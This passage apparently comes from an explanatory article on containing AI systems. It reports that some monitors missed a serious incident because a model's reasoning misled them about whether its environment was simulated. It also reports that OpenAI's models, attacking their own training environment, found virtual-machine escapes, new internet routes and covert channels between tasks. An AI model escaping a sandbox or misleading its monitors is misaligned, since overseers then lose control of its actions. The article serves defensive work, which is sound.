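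Models also serve as checkers, and a checker can make the same mistake as the component it checks. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring models would have caught its incidents. One group of monitors would have missed the most serious incident because they followed the model's reasoning and wrongly classified its environment as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions while a model is running, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

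### Using AI to strengthen the boundary

The ability to find rare faults also helps the people who build boundaries. Before OpenAI resumed training its most capable models, it had its strongest models attack the new training environment. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that the attacking models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. In November, OpenAI announced a further round in which researchers from an outside security company, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses.

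Defenders have some advantages in this search because they can start before the confined component runs, read the boundary's source code and repair the faults they find. But a list of repaired faults does not show how many remain. Some of the defects that Momeu and Sen's agents found in `git2` turned up in only one attempt, so further attempts would probably have found more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the defenders' present advantage "potentially temporary", because attackers can use the same abilities.

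Machine-checked proof can rule out whole classes of faults, however long a component searches for them. It also reduces the need to trust the proof's author, because a model can write a long proof and a small proof checker can test every step, much as LFI's verifier tests the output of a compiler that may be malicious. People still have to check that the proof is about the right property.

A proof also covers only the parts of a system that it includes. The proof about LFI's verifier, for example, leaves out the runtime. A proof about a sandbox's code would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because somebody had connected the test environment to the network incorrectly. An operator can check for such errors, for instance by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each run.
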